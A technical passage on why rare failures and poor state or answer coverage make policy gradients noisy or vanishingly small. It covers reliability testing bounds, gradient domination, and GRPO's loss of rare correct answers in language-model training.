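For small p and r ≥ 1/p, the right-hand side is approximately pr². The variance is therefore about 1/p when the penalty is exactly 1/p, and higher when the penalty is larger. In the running example, r is 10/p and the variance is about 10¹⁰, so the standard deviation per episode is about 100,000. The average over a batch of 10,000 episodes has a standard deviation of about 1,000, while the true value is about −9.

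The lemma concerns the return, although training needs the gradient. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues simply remark that if the objective is hard to estimate, its gradient must be harder. This isn't true of every policy (one that never varies its action in the dangerous state has no gradient there at all), but a short calculation gives a limit for the gradient too. Let g be one episode's contribution to a gradient coordinate, and suppose g is zero unless the rare event occurs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

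|E[g]| ≤ √p × √E[g²]

so the signal is at most √p times the typical size of a single contribution. With p = 10⁻⁸, the signal in one episode is at most a ten-thousandth of the noise. Changing r does not help, because it multiplies both sides by the same factor.

A baseline does not help much either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that it has to be estimated from the same returns, so the noise moves from the return into the baseline. They add that an accident with probability p per episode takes 1/p episodes to appear on average, and conclude that any method that learns from expected reward needs at least that many episodes.

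*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for policies that must also tolerate errors in the model of their environment. The proof compares two environments that differ in a single state. In one, action 0 always leads to the usual next state and action 1 fails to with probability p. In the other, the actions swap roles. If each action is tried N times, with N no more than 1/(4p), there is at least a 3/4 chance that every trial leads to the usual next state, in which case the data from the two environments are identical. Any learning algorithm therefore picks the wrong action in one of the environments with probability at least 3/8. With p = 10⁻⁸ and ten million trials of each action, the same argument gives a probability of at least 45%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

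Some methods work better than policy gradients when rewards are scarce. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet and André (2021) trained agents to choose a partner when most candidates would never cooperate. Policy gradients performed worse as willing partners became rarer, while an evolution strategy, which searches over policies without using the gradient, was unaffected. But an evolution strategy also compares policies by the rewards they earn, so it cannot compare how they handle an event that appears in no episode.

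### The curse of rarity

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes a related difficulty, in which ordinary episodes obscure the informative ones. Its theorem assumes that episodes that are not safety-critical contribute zero on average to a given coordinate of the gradient. Replacing each of those contributions with zero then leaves the expected gradient unchanged and cannot increase the variance.

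If we also assume that the average of Y² is the same in critical and ordinary episodes, the full estimate has at least 1/p times the variance of the estimate that uses only critical episodes. Liu and Feng say that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as −log₁₀ p, so they mean that the variance is proportional to 1/p.

Suppose critical episodes occur with probability p = 10⁻⁸ and every contribution has a typical size of 1. The true gradient can't exceed 10⁻⁸, and estimating it to within 10% takes about 10¹⁸ episodes if all of them are used. Setting the ordinary contributions to zero reduces this to 10¹⁰, or 100/p. It can't reduce the number further because the estimate still requires enough critical episodes.

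Liu and Feng argue that the equal-size assumption is roughly right early in training, when a network's parameters are random. It fails in the running example, where a contribution from the dangerous state can be 10⁸ and an ordinary one is around 1. Nearly all the variance comes from the dangerous state, so removing the ordinary episodes would barely reduce it. How much their remedy helps therefore depends on the size of the penalty and on whether the critical episodes can be identified, a task Liu and Feng call non-trivial.

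They observe more generally that the problem gets worse as the policy improves, because a safer policy produces fewer failures to learn from. A policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes supplies about ten failures in every batch of 10,000. If it fails once in 100,000 episodes, nine out of ten batches contain no failures, and if it fails once in 100 million, nine out of ten training runs contain none.

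Software engineers saw the same pattern decades earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, tabulate the debugging of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Engineers find and remove the most frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

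### What a clean evaluation shows

Suppose the engineers freeze the policy and run n independent test episodes without a failure. A policy with failure rate p has probability (1 − p)^n of completing all n episodes without a failure. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. A policy with a higher rate would fail at least once in n episodes with probability at least 95%.

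Ten million episodes without a failure therefore give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷ on the failure rate. At 10⁹ uses a day, that bound still allows about 300 failures a day. The policy in the example causes about ten a day, and it passes this test nine times out of ten.

The 10⁷ training episodes would not count as such a test even if none had failed, because they came from 1,000 successive policies. A test also no longer applies once the engineers change the policy in response to a failure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only test for this is another long run without failures.

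The rule of three also implies that a test has to grow in proportion to the deployment. The engineers need 3U trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the expected number of failures in U uses is at most one. In the example, that is three billion trials for one day of use and about a trillion for a year.

A Bayesian calculation gives a similar result. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution for someone's beliefs about the failure rate before the test, and updates it on the results. Beck and Zuev start with all failure rates equally likely, and after n clean trials this again gives a 95% bound of about 3/n. Littlewood and Strigini use a different prior to represent ignorance, and find that after a clean period of length t₀, the chance of surviving a further period t is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the chance of another clean period of the same length is 50%. In the example, there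 is an even chance of a failure within the next ten million uses, or about 14 minutes of deployment, and the chance of a clean first day is about 1%.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard error bound for averages, is much weaker here. It assumes only that the n values are independent and lie in a range of width W. With 95% confidence, the true mean is then at most

W × √(ln 20 / (2n))

below the sample mean. With W = 10⁹ and n = 10⁷, this is about 387,000 per episode, for a policy that normally earns at most 1. Reducing it to 1 would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ episodes. The bound is so loose because it uses only the range, so it has to allow for distributions in which huge losses are common, although a clean sample all but rules those out. The rule of three uses the fact that there were no failures and limits the expected loss to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ × 10⁹ = 300. This is over a thousand times tighter,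 but still too loose to show whether the policy does more good than harm.

### Testing life-critical software

Aviation regulators had already set targets in this range. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

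Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to show by testing that software has at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once reduces the expected wait for a single failure to 114 years. A statistical test with reasonable error rates needs about three failures, which would take about 342 years.

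Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating from the rate at which debugging improves a program. They fitted a trend to an experiment in which five repairs had reduced one program's failure rate from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. (Later methods extrapolate from how close a system comes to failing.)

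They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing become 1.3 years. Many policies trained by reinforcement learning resemble this case, because a simulator can run thousands of episodes in parallel. Running the three billion failure-free trials needed for one day of use would take as much computing as three days of deployment, which is a lot but feasible.

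In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then becomes whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are correct. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the simulator omits the dangerous state, a billion episodes without a failure won't reveal whether it does.

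According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Knowledge that replaces trials

All these numbers assume that the trials are the only evidence. Someone who already has good reason to expect a low failure rate needs fewer trials, but at very low failure rates, nearly all the confidence has to come from that prior evidence. For example, under one of the priors that Littlewood and Strigini's formula allows, a person might start with even odds that the next billion episodes will be free of failures. After observing ten million episodes without a failure, they would have even odds for the next 1.01 billion, an increase of 1%.

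A development method's past success is one source of prior confidence, but that confidence builds slowly. If a method has met its target in all of n projects, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will do so in the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. A mathematical proof can give much more confidence, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

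Using a system's structure can save far more trials. Suppose two separately built controllers check each other, and the system fails only when both fail on the same input. If each fails once in 10,000 inputs and the failures are independent, the system fails once in 100 million. Measuring each controller's failure rate to within 10% would take a million trials, while measuring the whole system's rate directly to the same precision would take 10¹⁰.

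The saving depends entirely on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independent versions would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens even when separate teams write the versions, because some inputs are harder than others, so an input on which one version fails is more likely to make another fail. Two neural networks trained on similar data seem at least as likely to fail together. Testing for independence directly runs into the original problem, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. In Butler and Finelli's example, independent versions would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If the true rate were once in 10⁷ hours, a thousand times higher, a hundred years of testing would probably still show no joint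 failure.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini put more weight on evidence that a system has no faults at all. They call the probability of this its *probability of perfection*. Suppose a proof and careful review justify 90% confidence that a policy never acts wrongly in the dangerous state, and that otherwise it fails at a rate of 10⁻⁸. Ten million clean episodes raise that confidence only to 90.9%, but the chance that the policy never fails stays at least 90% however many times it is used. They also rejected the common reading of their earlier paper as setting a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on the failure rate anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing its owners can do.

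Engineers can also design the system so that its learned part does not need such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any further protection had to come from separate mechanisms. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took a similar approach to driving. Their learned policy chooses only goals, such as a target speed and which cars to let pass. A conventional planner then finds a path that meets fixed safety constraints, so preventing accidents no longer depends on a penalty of order 1/p. But the constraints keep the car away from the predicted positions of other vehicles, so a rare prediction error can still cause a collision.

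## Why a small gradient does not show that a policy is good

Rare losses make the gradient hard to estimate. But suppose the engineers could compute the gradient of J_train exactly, and trained the policy until this gradient was nearly zero. No small change to θ would then improve the policy noticeably. Even so, we could conclude that the policy is close to the best possible only if training gives enough probability to the states that a better policy would visit.

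Expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, so a zero gradient need not mark the maximum, as it would for a concave function, which is shaped like a single dome. Agarwal and colleagues show that it is not concave with a task that pays r only if the policy makes two right choices in a row. A policy that makes each right choice with probability 3/4 earns 9r/16, and one that does so with probability 1/4 earns r/16. If the function were concave, the policy halfway between them would earn at least their average, 5r/16, but it earns only r/4. Any proof that a small gradient implies a good policy therefore has to use the structure of reinforcement learning.

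### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, provided the main tool, a formula for the difference in value between any two policies. It includes the discount factor γ, which we can read as the probability that an episode continues after each step. Episodes then last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. Write V_π for the expected return of policy π, and d_π(s) for the share of time it spends in state s. The *performance difference lemma* is

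V_π′ − V_π = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s d_π′(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A_π(s, a)

The gain from replacing π with π′ is thus the average episode length times the average advantage of the actions that π′ takes. The advantages are relative to π, but the average weights each state by how often π′ visits it.

To prove it, we run the new policy and record the old policy's expected return from each state visited. At each step, the reward plus the old policy's expected return from the next state, minus its expected return from the current one, is on average the advantage of the action taken. When we add these up over an episode, the old policy's expected return from each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's expected return from the start.

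If π′ is an optimal policy, the formula gives the *shortfall* of π, which is how far its value is below the best achievable value. The gradient contains the same advantages but weights them by how often the current policy visits each state. Kakade and Langford call this difference in weights a "measure mismatch".

### An example with three states

Suppose an environment has three states, called start, middle and goal, and γ = 0.9. Going forward leads from start to middle and from middle to goal. Going forward in the goal state keeps the agent there and earns 1. Any other action earns nothing and leads to start. The optimal policy always goes forward and has an expected return of 8.1. The current policy goes forward with probability 0.01 in every state and has an expected return of 0.000008.

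The table compares the shortfall with the *predicted gain*, the improvement we would expect from always going forward if the gradient stayed constant along the way. Each state's contribution to the shortfall is 10 (the average episode length) times the share of time the optimal policy spends in that state times the advantage. To calculate the predicted gain, we use the current policy's share of time instead.

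| State | Optimal policy's share of time | Current policy's share of time | Advantage of going forward | Contribution to shortfall | Contribution to predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.991 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 | 0.0008 |
| Middle | 0.09 | 0.0089 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| Goal | 0.81 | 0.00008 | 0.999 | 8.09 | 0.0008 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 8.10 | 0.0024 |

The current policy could gain 8.1, but the gradient predicts a gain of only 0.0024. Going forward barely helps in the start state, where the policy spends nearly all its time, because the policy will probably turn back before it earns anything. Going forward helps a great deal in the goal state, but the policy is almost never there.

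### The gradient domination lemma

How large can the shortfall be when the predicted gain is small? Agarwal and colleagues answer this for a policy whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves. Let w(s) be the probability that a training episode starts in state s, let d_π be the current policy's visitation from those starts, and let d* be an optimal policy's visitation from the starts that matter in use. Write G for the largest predicted gain from a switch to any other policy. The *gradient domination lemma* is

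shortfall ≤ max_s [d*(s)/d_π(s)] × G ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × max_s [d*(s)/w(s)] × G

The factor G measures how flat the objective is at the current policy. If the gradient has length g and there are S states, G is at most 2√S × g, so a small gradient makes G small. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the average episode length. The remaining factor, max_s [d*(s)/w(s)], is the *distribution mismatch coefficient*, the largest ratio, over all states, of the time an optimal policy spends in a state to the probability that training starts there.

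The performance difference lemma expresses the shortfall as a sum of advantages weighted by the optimal policy's visits. In each state, we replace the advantage of the optimal policy's action with the largest advantage of any action, which can only increase the sum. This largest advantage is never negative, because the advantages average to zero under the current policy. We can therefore bound the sum by replacing the optimal policy's visits with the current policy's and multiplying by the largest ratio of the optimal policy's visits to the current policy's in any state. The sum weighted by the current policy's visits is G, which proves the first inequality. The second follows because an episode spends on average at least a fraction 1 − γ of its time in its first state, so d_π(s) is at least (1 − γ)w(s).

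In the example, the largest ratio between the two policies' visits is 0.81/0.000081 = 10,000, in the goal state. The first inequality therefore allows a shortfall of up to 24, while the actual shortfall is 8.1. The mismatch coefficient depends on where training episodes start. The next table assumes that the policy is always used from the start state and that training has reduced G to 0.001.

| Training starts in start / middle / goal | Ratios d*/w | Mismatch coefficient | Largest possible shortfall |
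|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 9% / 81% | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| One third each | 0.3, 0.27, 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.024 |
| 90% / 9% / 1% | 0.11, 1, 81 | 81 | 0.81 |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 0.1, infinite, infinite | infinite | no guarantee |

Xiao (2022) notes in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* that the coefficient is finite only if training gives positive probability to every state the optimal policy visits, and that with uniform starts it is at most the number of states. Training can start often in states that the optimal policy rarely visits without making the coefficient large, as long as enough probability remains for the states it visits more often.

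Uniform starts also make the gradient larger. For the policy that goes forward 1% of the time, they raise G from 0.0024 to about 0.34. The shortfall is then at most 10 × 2.43 × 0.34, or about 8.4, which is close to its true value of 8.1.

The coefficient also affects training time. Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on the action probabilities finds a policy within ε of optimal after a number of updates proportional to the square of the coefficient, divided by ε². By this bound, starting in the goal state 1% of the time instead of a third of the time could make training about 1,100 times longer. Xiao improved the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε, but the bound still grows with the square of the coefficient.

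### A chain where the exact gradient vanishes

Agarwal and colleagues constructed a longer version of the three-state problem to show that some condition like the coefficient is unavoidable, not just a product of the method of proof. Their chain has H + 2 states. Every episode begins at the left end, and the only reward is 1 per step at the right end. In each of the H states between the ends, one action moves right and three move left. The discount factor is H/(H + 1), so the average episode length is H + 1.

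Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability but moves right with probability less than 1/4 in each state. For long enough chains, they prove that

gradient norm ≤ (1/3)^(H/4) and shortfall ≥ (H + 1)/8 − (H + 1)²/3^H

With H = 600, the gradient norm is below 10⁻⁷¹ and the shortfall is at least 75. The lower bound of 75 is loose, because the optimal policy earns about 220 and the other policy earns almost nothing. A gradient this small would round to zero in 32-bit floating point, a common format in machine learning.

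The proof covers the first derivative only when H is at least about 562, and the second only when H is at least about 900. The gradient is also small in shorter chains, as the three-state example shows, but this theorem does not bound it there. The result for higher derivatives matters because some optimisation methods use curvature to escape flat regions, and the curvature is also tiny in a long chain.

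These gradients are exact, so they are small because of poor coverage, not noise. In the running example, almost every batch gave an estimate of 0 for a gradient of 0.9, but enough episodes would correct the estimate. In the chain, almost any batch also gives an estimate of 0, but the error is less than 10⁻⁷¹, so a larger batch would only confirm that the gradient is nearly zero.

Kakade and Langford point out that an estimate of zero can be accurate about the size of a gradient but give no information about its direction, which is needed for training. In their example of a chain of 50 states, two of the three actions move left, away from the goal, and a policy that chooses actions at random takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach it.

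Training can also create poor coverage that the initial policy did not have. In another of their examples, the environment has two states, and the initial policy spends 80% of its time in the first and 20% in the second. Staying in the first state earns an immediate reward, so the gradient makes staying more likely. The policy then visits the second state less often, which slows learning there. In this calculation, which also has no sampling error, the second state's share of time falls from 0.2 to about 10⁻⁷, and the average reward stays on a long plateau before the policy improves.

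### Ways around the chain

The chain is hard only for methods that search for a small gradient. Agarwal and colleagues note that E³ and R-MAX, two algorithms that direct exploration toward unfamiliar states, can solve the chain with a number of samples that grows polynomially with its length.

Occasional random actions are not enough, because in the chain a random action moves left three times out of four. *Policy Gradient with Tree Search* (2025) points out that even when a policy takes a random action with a fixed probability, the mismatch between how often it visits each state and how often the optimal policy does can grow exponentially with the number of states.

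Kakade and Langford proposed starting training episodes from a more uniform distribution of states, and suggested using prior knowledge of where a good policy tends to go to choose it. This requires a simulator or another way to place the system in a chosen state, a much stronger assumption than being able to run it from its usual start. It also makes the training objective differ from the deployment objective. This is harmless if the policy class includes an optimal policy, because that policy is best from every starting state. Otherwise, the policy that does best from the training starts may do poorly from the real ones. Kakade and Langford therefore also considered mixing the training and real starting distributions.

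Choosing the starting states does not always help. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) considers systems that run indefinitely with the objective of maximizing long-run average reward. Where such a system starts eventually stops affecting which states it visits, so no choice of starting distribution can limit the mismatch.

Another approach is to change the update by using the *natural policy gradient*, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix that measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy's actions in the states it visits. In a tabular softmax policy, this cancels the visitation and the action probability from the gradient, so each parameter θ_{s,a} changes in proportion to the advantage alone. In the three-state example, the largest change is therefore in the goal state, even though the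 policy hardly ever goes there.

With exact gradients, Agarwal and colleagues prove that this method comes within ε of optimal after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates. The bound doesn't depend on the mismatch coefficient or the number of states. For the chain with H = 600, about 720,000 updates are enough to come within 1 point of the optimal value. But each update needs the exact advantage of every action in every reachable state, and we can't measure the advantages at the right end by running a policy that almost never gets there. When Agarwal and colleagues replace exact advantages with a fitted approximation, one version of their bound again includes the mismatch coefficient, multiplied by the approximation error that would remain even with unlimited data.

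### Actions and answers with very low probability

Softmax policies, which are common in practice, can be poor and still have a small gradient, even when every state is well covered. The gradient for an action contains the factor π(a | s), so it can be tiny if the policy almost never takes the better action. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026) gives a softmax version of gradient domination that depends on the mismatch coefficient and on the smallest probability that the policy gives to the optimal action in any state during training.

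That probability can become extremely small. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed an environment with at most three actions per state, uniform starting states and an initial policy that chooses uniformly among actions. The mismatch coefficient is at most the number of states. Even with exact gradients, the time to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 grows faster than exponentially in the average episode length. The environment contains a chain of key states, and the time each one takes is at least roughly the time taken by the key state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one key state takes a million updates, the key state two places later takes at least a billion.

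Agarwal and colleagues show that a penalty on very small action probabilities can prevent this. With the penalty, a small gradient again implies a small shortfall, up to a term proportional to the mismatch coefficient. The penalty solves the problem of improbable actions, but training still has to cover the states.

A language model can have the same problem with a single prompt. Suppose it gives a bad answer (reward 0) with probability 0.9, a mediocre one (reward 0.6) with probability 0.0999 and an excellent one (reward 1) with probability 0.0001. The average reward is about 0.06. In a tabular softmax policy, the gradient is 0.0999 × 0.54 = 0.054 for the mediocre answer's parameter and 0.0001 × 0.94 = 0.000094 for the excellent one's. Training initially raises the mediocre answer's parameter about 570 times faster than the excellent one's.

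*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that exact policy gradients can stall near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. It also shows that if two reward functions differ only on answers with a low enough initial probability, the policies trained on them stay almost the same for a given training time. The probability required shrinks exponentially as the training time increases. The reward for a brilliant but improbable answer can therefore have almost no effect on training, even if every update includes it. In practice there is a further obstacle, because updates use only sampled answers and the model may never sample some correct ones.

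Their results also imply that a wrong reward can sometimes help. Giving the mediocre answer a low reward stops training from pushing the policy toward it, which leaves more probability for the excellent one.

### A reward that barely separates the answers

In the cases so far, the gradient is small because the policy rarely reaches the right states or takes the right actions. It can also be small because the reward is nearly the same for all the answers the policy produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model trained on people's preferences between answers.

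*Reward variance* is the variance of the reward over the answers that the policy gives to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled answers. If the reward variance is low, the advantages are small and so is the gradient. Reward variance differs from the variance of the gradient estimate, which measures noise and makes training unreliable when it is high. Low reward variance makes training slow even when the gradients are exact.

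Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. They also show that a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly, because its higher derivatives are small too.

People usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy depends only on the order, so a model that scores three answers 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 can be perfectly accurate and still provide almost no gradient. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a tabular policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. They also prove that a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can make the true reward rise quickly, by scoring one good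 answer much higher than all the others.

They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true reward's scores while keeping their ranking. They put all the rewards on the same scale because multiplying a reward by a constant changes its variance.

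| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed version of the true reward | 0.111 | 100% |
| Trained model with the highest variance | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained model with the lowest variance | 0.314 | 58.7% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the true reward. Across the six reward models, the increase in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the compressed model was included, and Razin and colleagues caution that the relationship varies with the choice of reward models.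 An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

The advantage of an inaccurate reward with high variance may not last. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models, and Razin and colleagues warn that it can start to fall as the policy exploits those models' errors. They also considered natural policy gradients as a remedy for flat objectives, but judged them impractical for large language models because the method requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the language model has parameters.

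Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's answers but nearly equal scores to all the likely answers of another. In a second experiment, with several language models and four publicly available reward models, the best reward model differed between language models. One of the four had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest increase in true reward.

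## Correct answers that are never sampled in language-model training

When a checker marks answers only as right or wrong, all the answers in a sampled group often get the same mark, and the group then has no effect on training. A group with both right and wrong answers can still lack a correct answer that the model rarely gives. Training on such groups tends to make that answer even rarer while the model's accuracy goes up.

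### Groups that give no signal

*I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often a GRPO group gives no signal because every answer in it is wrong. If the model solves a prompt with probability p and gives K independent answers, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. For K = 16, this is about 18.5% at p = 0.1, 2.8% at p = 0.2 and 0.3% at p = 0.3. Groups in which every answer is correct also give no signal, and at p = 0.9 the probability of such a group is about 18.5%.

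The share of groups with no correct answer depends on how success rates vary between prompts, as well as on their average. Suppose the model solves half the prompts in a collection 20% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is again 10%, but 51% of groups contain no correct answer. With that average, any variation between prompts raises the share above 18.5%, because the probability that all K samples fail, (1 − p)^K, is a convex function of the success rate p.

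On the hardest prompts, every attempt in a group can fail, which leaves the model with nothing to learn from. The problem is worst in tasks with many steps. In *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) consider a task that needs H correct actions in a row, where the policy gets each one right with probability ε. With K attempts per group, the expected number of groups before the first success is at least 1/(K × ε^H). For H = 20, ε = 0.5 and K = 8, this bound is about 131,000 groups.

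### Mixed groups that miss a rare answer

Suppose a mathematics problem has a common algebraic solution and a rare geometric one. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) calculate in *F-GRPO* how often a group of sampled answers changes the policy without containing the rare solution. Let μ be the probability that an answer is correct, τ the probability that it is the rare correct one, and N the group size.

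All N answers miss the rare solution with probability (1 − τ)^N. From this we subtract the groups that give no signal. Either every answer is correct but none is the rare one, with probability (μ − τ)^N, or every answer is wrong, with probability (1 − μ)^N. The *tail-miss probability* is therefore

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

For μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, it gives:

| Group size N | Group has both right and wrong answers | Group contains the rare solution | Group changes the policy without the rare solution |
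|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 49% |
| 8 | 99% | 8% | 92% |
| 32 | nearly 100% | 28% | 72% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.7% |

Medium-sized groups are the worst because a group needs only a few answers to include both a success and a failure, but about 1/τ answers to include the rare solution. Half the groups of two have no effect and so do no harm. Groups of eight nearly always have an effect but nearly always miss the rare solution. The worst size here is seven. If the model solved the problem only 10% of the time, with τ still at 0.01, the worst size would be about 25.

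The formula counts misses per group, so small groups look safer partly because each one trains on fewer answers. Sixteen groups of two use as many answers as one group of 32, but they produce an average of nearly eight updates without the rare solution, compared with 0.72 for the large group.

### How a correct answer loses probability

In one example, a tabular softmax policy assigns probability 0.49 to the common solution, 0.01 to the rare solution, and 0.01 to each of fifty wrong answers. A group of eight samples contains the common solution four times and four different wrong answers. GRPO gives each correct sample an advantage of 1 and each wrong one an advantage of −1.

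With a step size of 1, the common solution's parameter rises by 0.5 and those of the four wrong answers fall by 0.125 each. No other parameter changes, including the rare solution's. But the probabilities have to add up to 1, so when the common solution's probability rises to 0.615, the rare one's drops by about a quarter, from 0.010 to 0.0076. Accuracy has gone up from 50% to 62%, but the rare solution is now less likely to appear in the next group. Plyusov and colleagues prove that the same can happen under a slightly different update, which also lowers the parameters of unsampled answers directly when the group's rewards are positive enough.

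A larger group would not stop the rare solution from losing probability in this example. The exact gradient changes each answer's parameter in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.245 for the common solution and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for the rare one. The common solution's parameter grows so much faster that the rare solution still loses probability, at an initial rate of about 11% per unit of step size. When one correct answer dominates, this loss occurs even with the exact gradient, and unlucky sampling speeds it up.

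To see the effect of sampling more clearly, Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible actions, of which 10,000 were correct. All but one of the correct actions started with a probability of 0.000063. Total accuracy rose at every group size from 2 to 131,072. However, small and large groups preserved more of the correct actions' initial probability than middle-sized ones, where training concentrated on a small subset of the correct actions. Only groups of 131,072 preserved nearly all of it throughout training. The range of group sizes that preserve less depends on the initial distribution, so these numbers don't apply to language models.

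They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct. The last column shows how much training reduced the probability of a fixed set of correct solutions that were already rare, measured as the increase in their negative log-probability.

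| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Loss on rare correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9% | 70.5% | |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 0.44 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% | 0.46 |

With GRPO, single-answer accuracy rises steadily with group size, but pass@256 is lowest at a group size of eight, which is a common choice. Rare solutions also lose the most probability at that size.

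Plyusov and colleagues propose a remedy, F-GRPO, which multiplies all the advantages in a group by (1 − share of correct answers)^γ. With γ = 0.5, a group with seven correct answers out of eight keeps 35% of its weight, and a group with one keeps 94%. The method can't identify the rare solutions, so it weakens updates on prompts where the common ones already succeed. With groups of eight, it raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3%, about the same as GRPO with groups four times as large.

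Much of that gain may come from smaller steps. When Plyusov and colleagues lowered GRPO's learning rate to match the average reduction in F-GRPO's advantages, pass@256 reached 69.2%. F-GRPO still did better on both measures, but only by about one point.

Competition between solutions to the same problem can't be the whole explanation either. Plyusov and colleagues also trained a small model on mazes with a single target path each. Pass@k for large k often fell early in training, even though there were no alternative solutions to lose. Updates on some mazes had apparently made the correct paths through others less likely.

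### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that a rare answer can lose enough probability under the exact gradient to stall training, even when the model starts out giving the best answer often. They call this *coverage collapse*.

They define the *response coverage* of a policy π as

C_π = average over prompts of 1/π(best answers | prompt)

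For a single prompt, response coverage is the average number of answers we would have to draw to see a best one. If a policy gives a best answer half the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another, its response coverage across the two is (2 + 100)/2 = 51. Lower values are better. The measure plays a similar role to the distribution mismatch coefficient, with answers in place of states.

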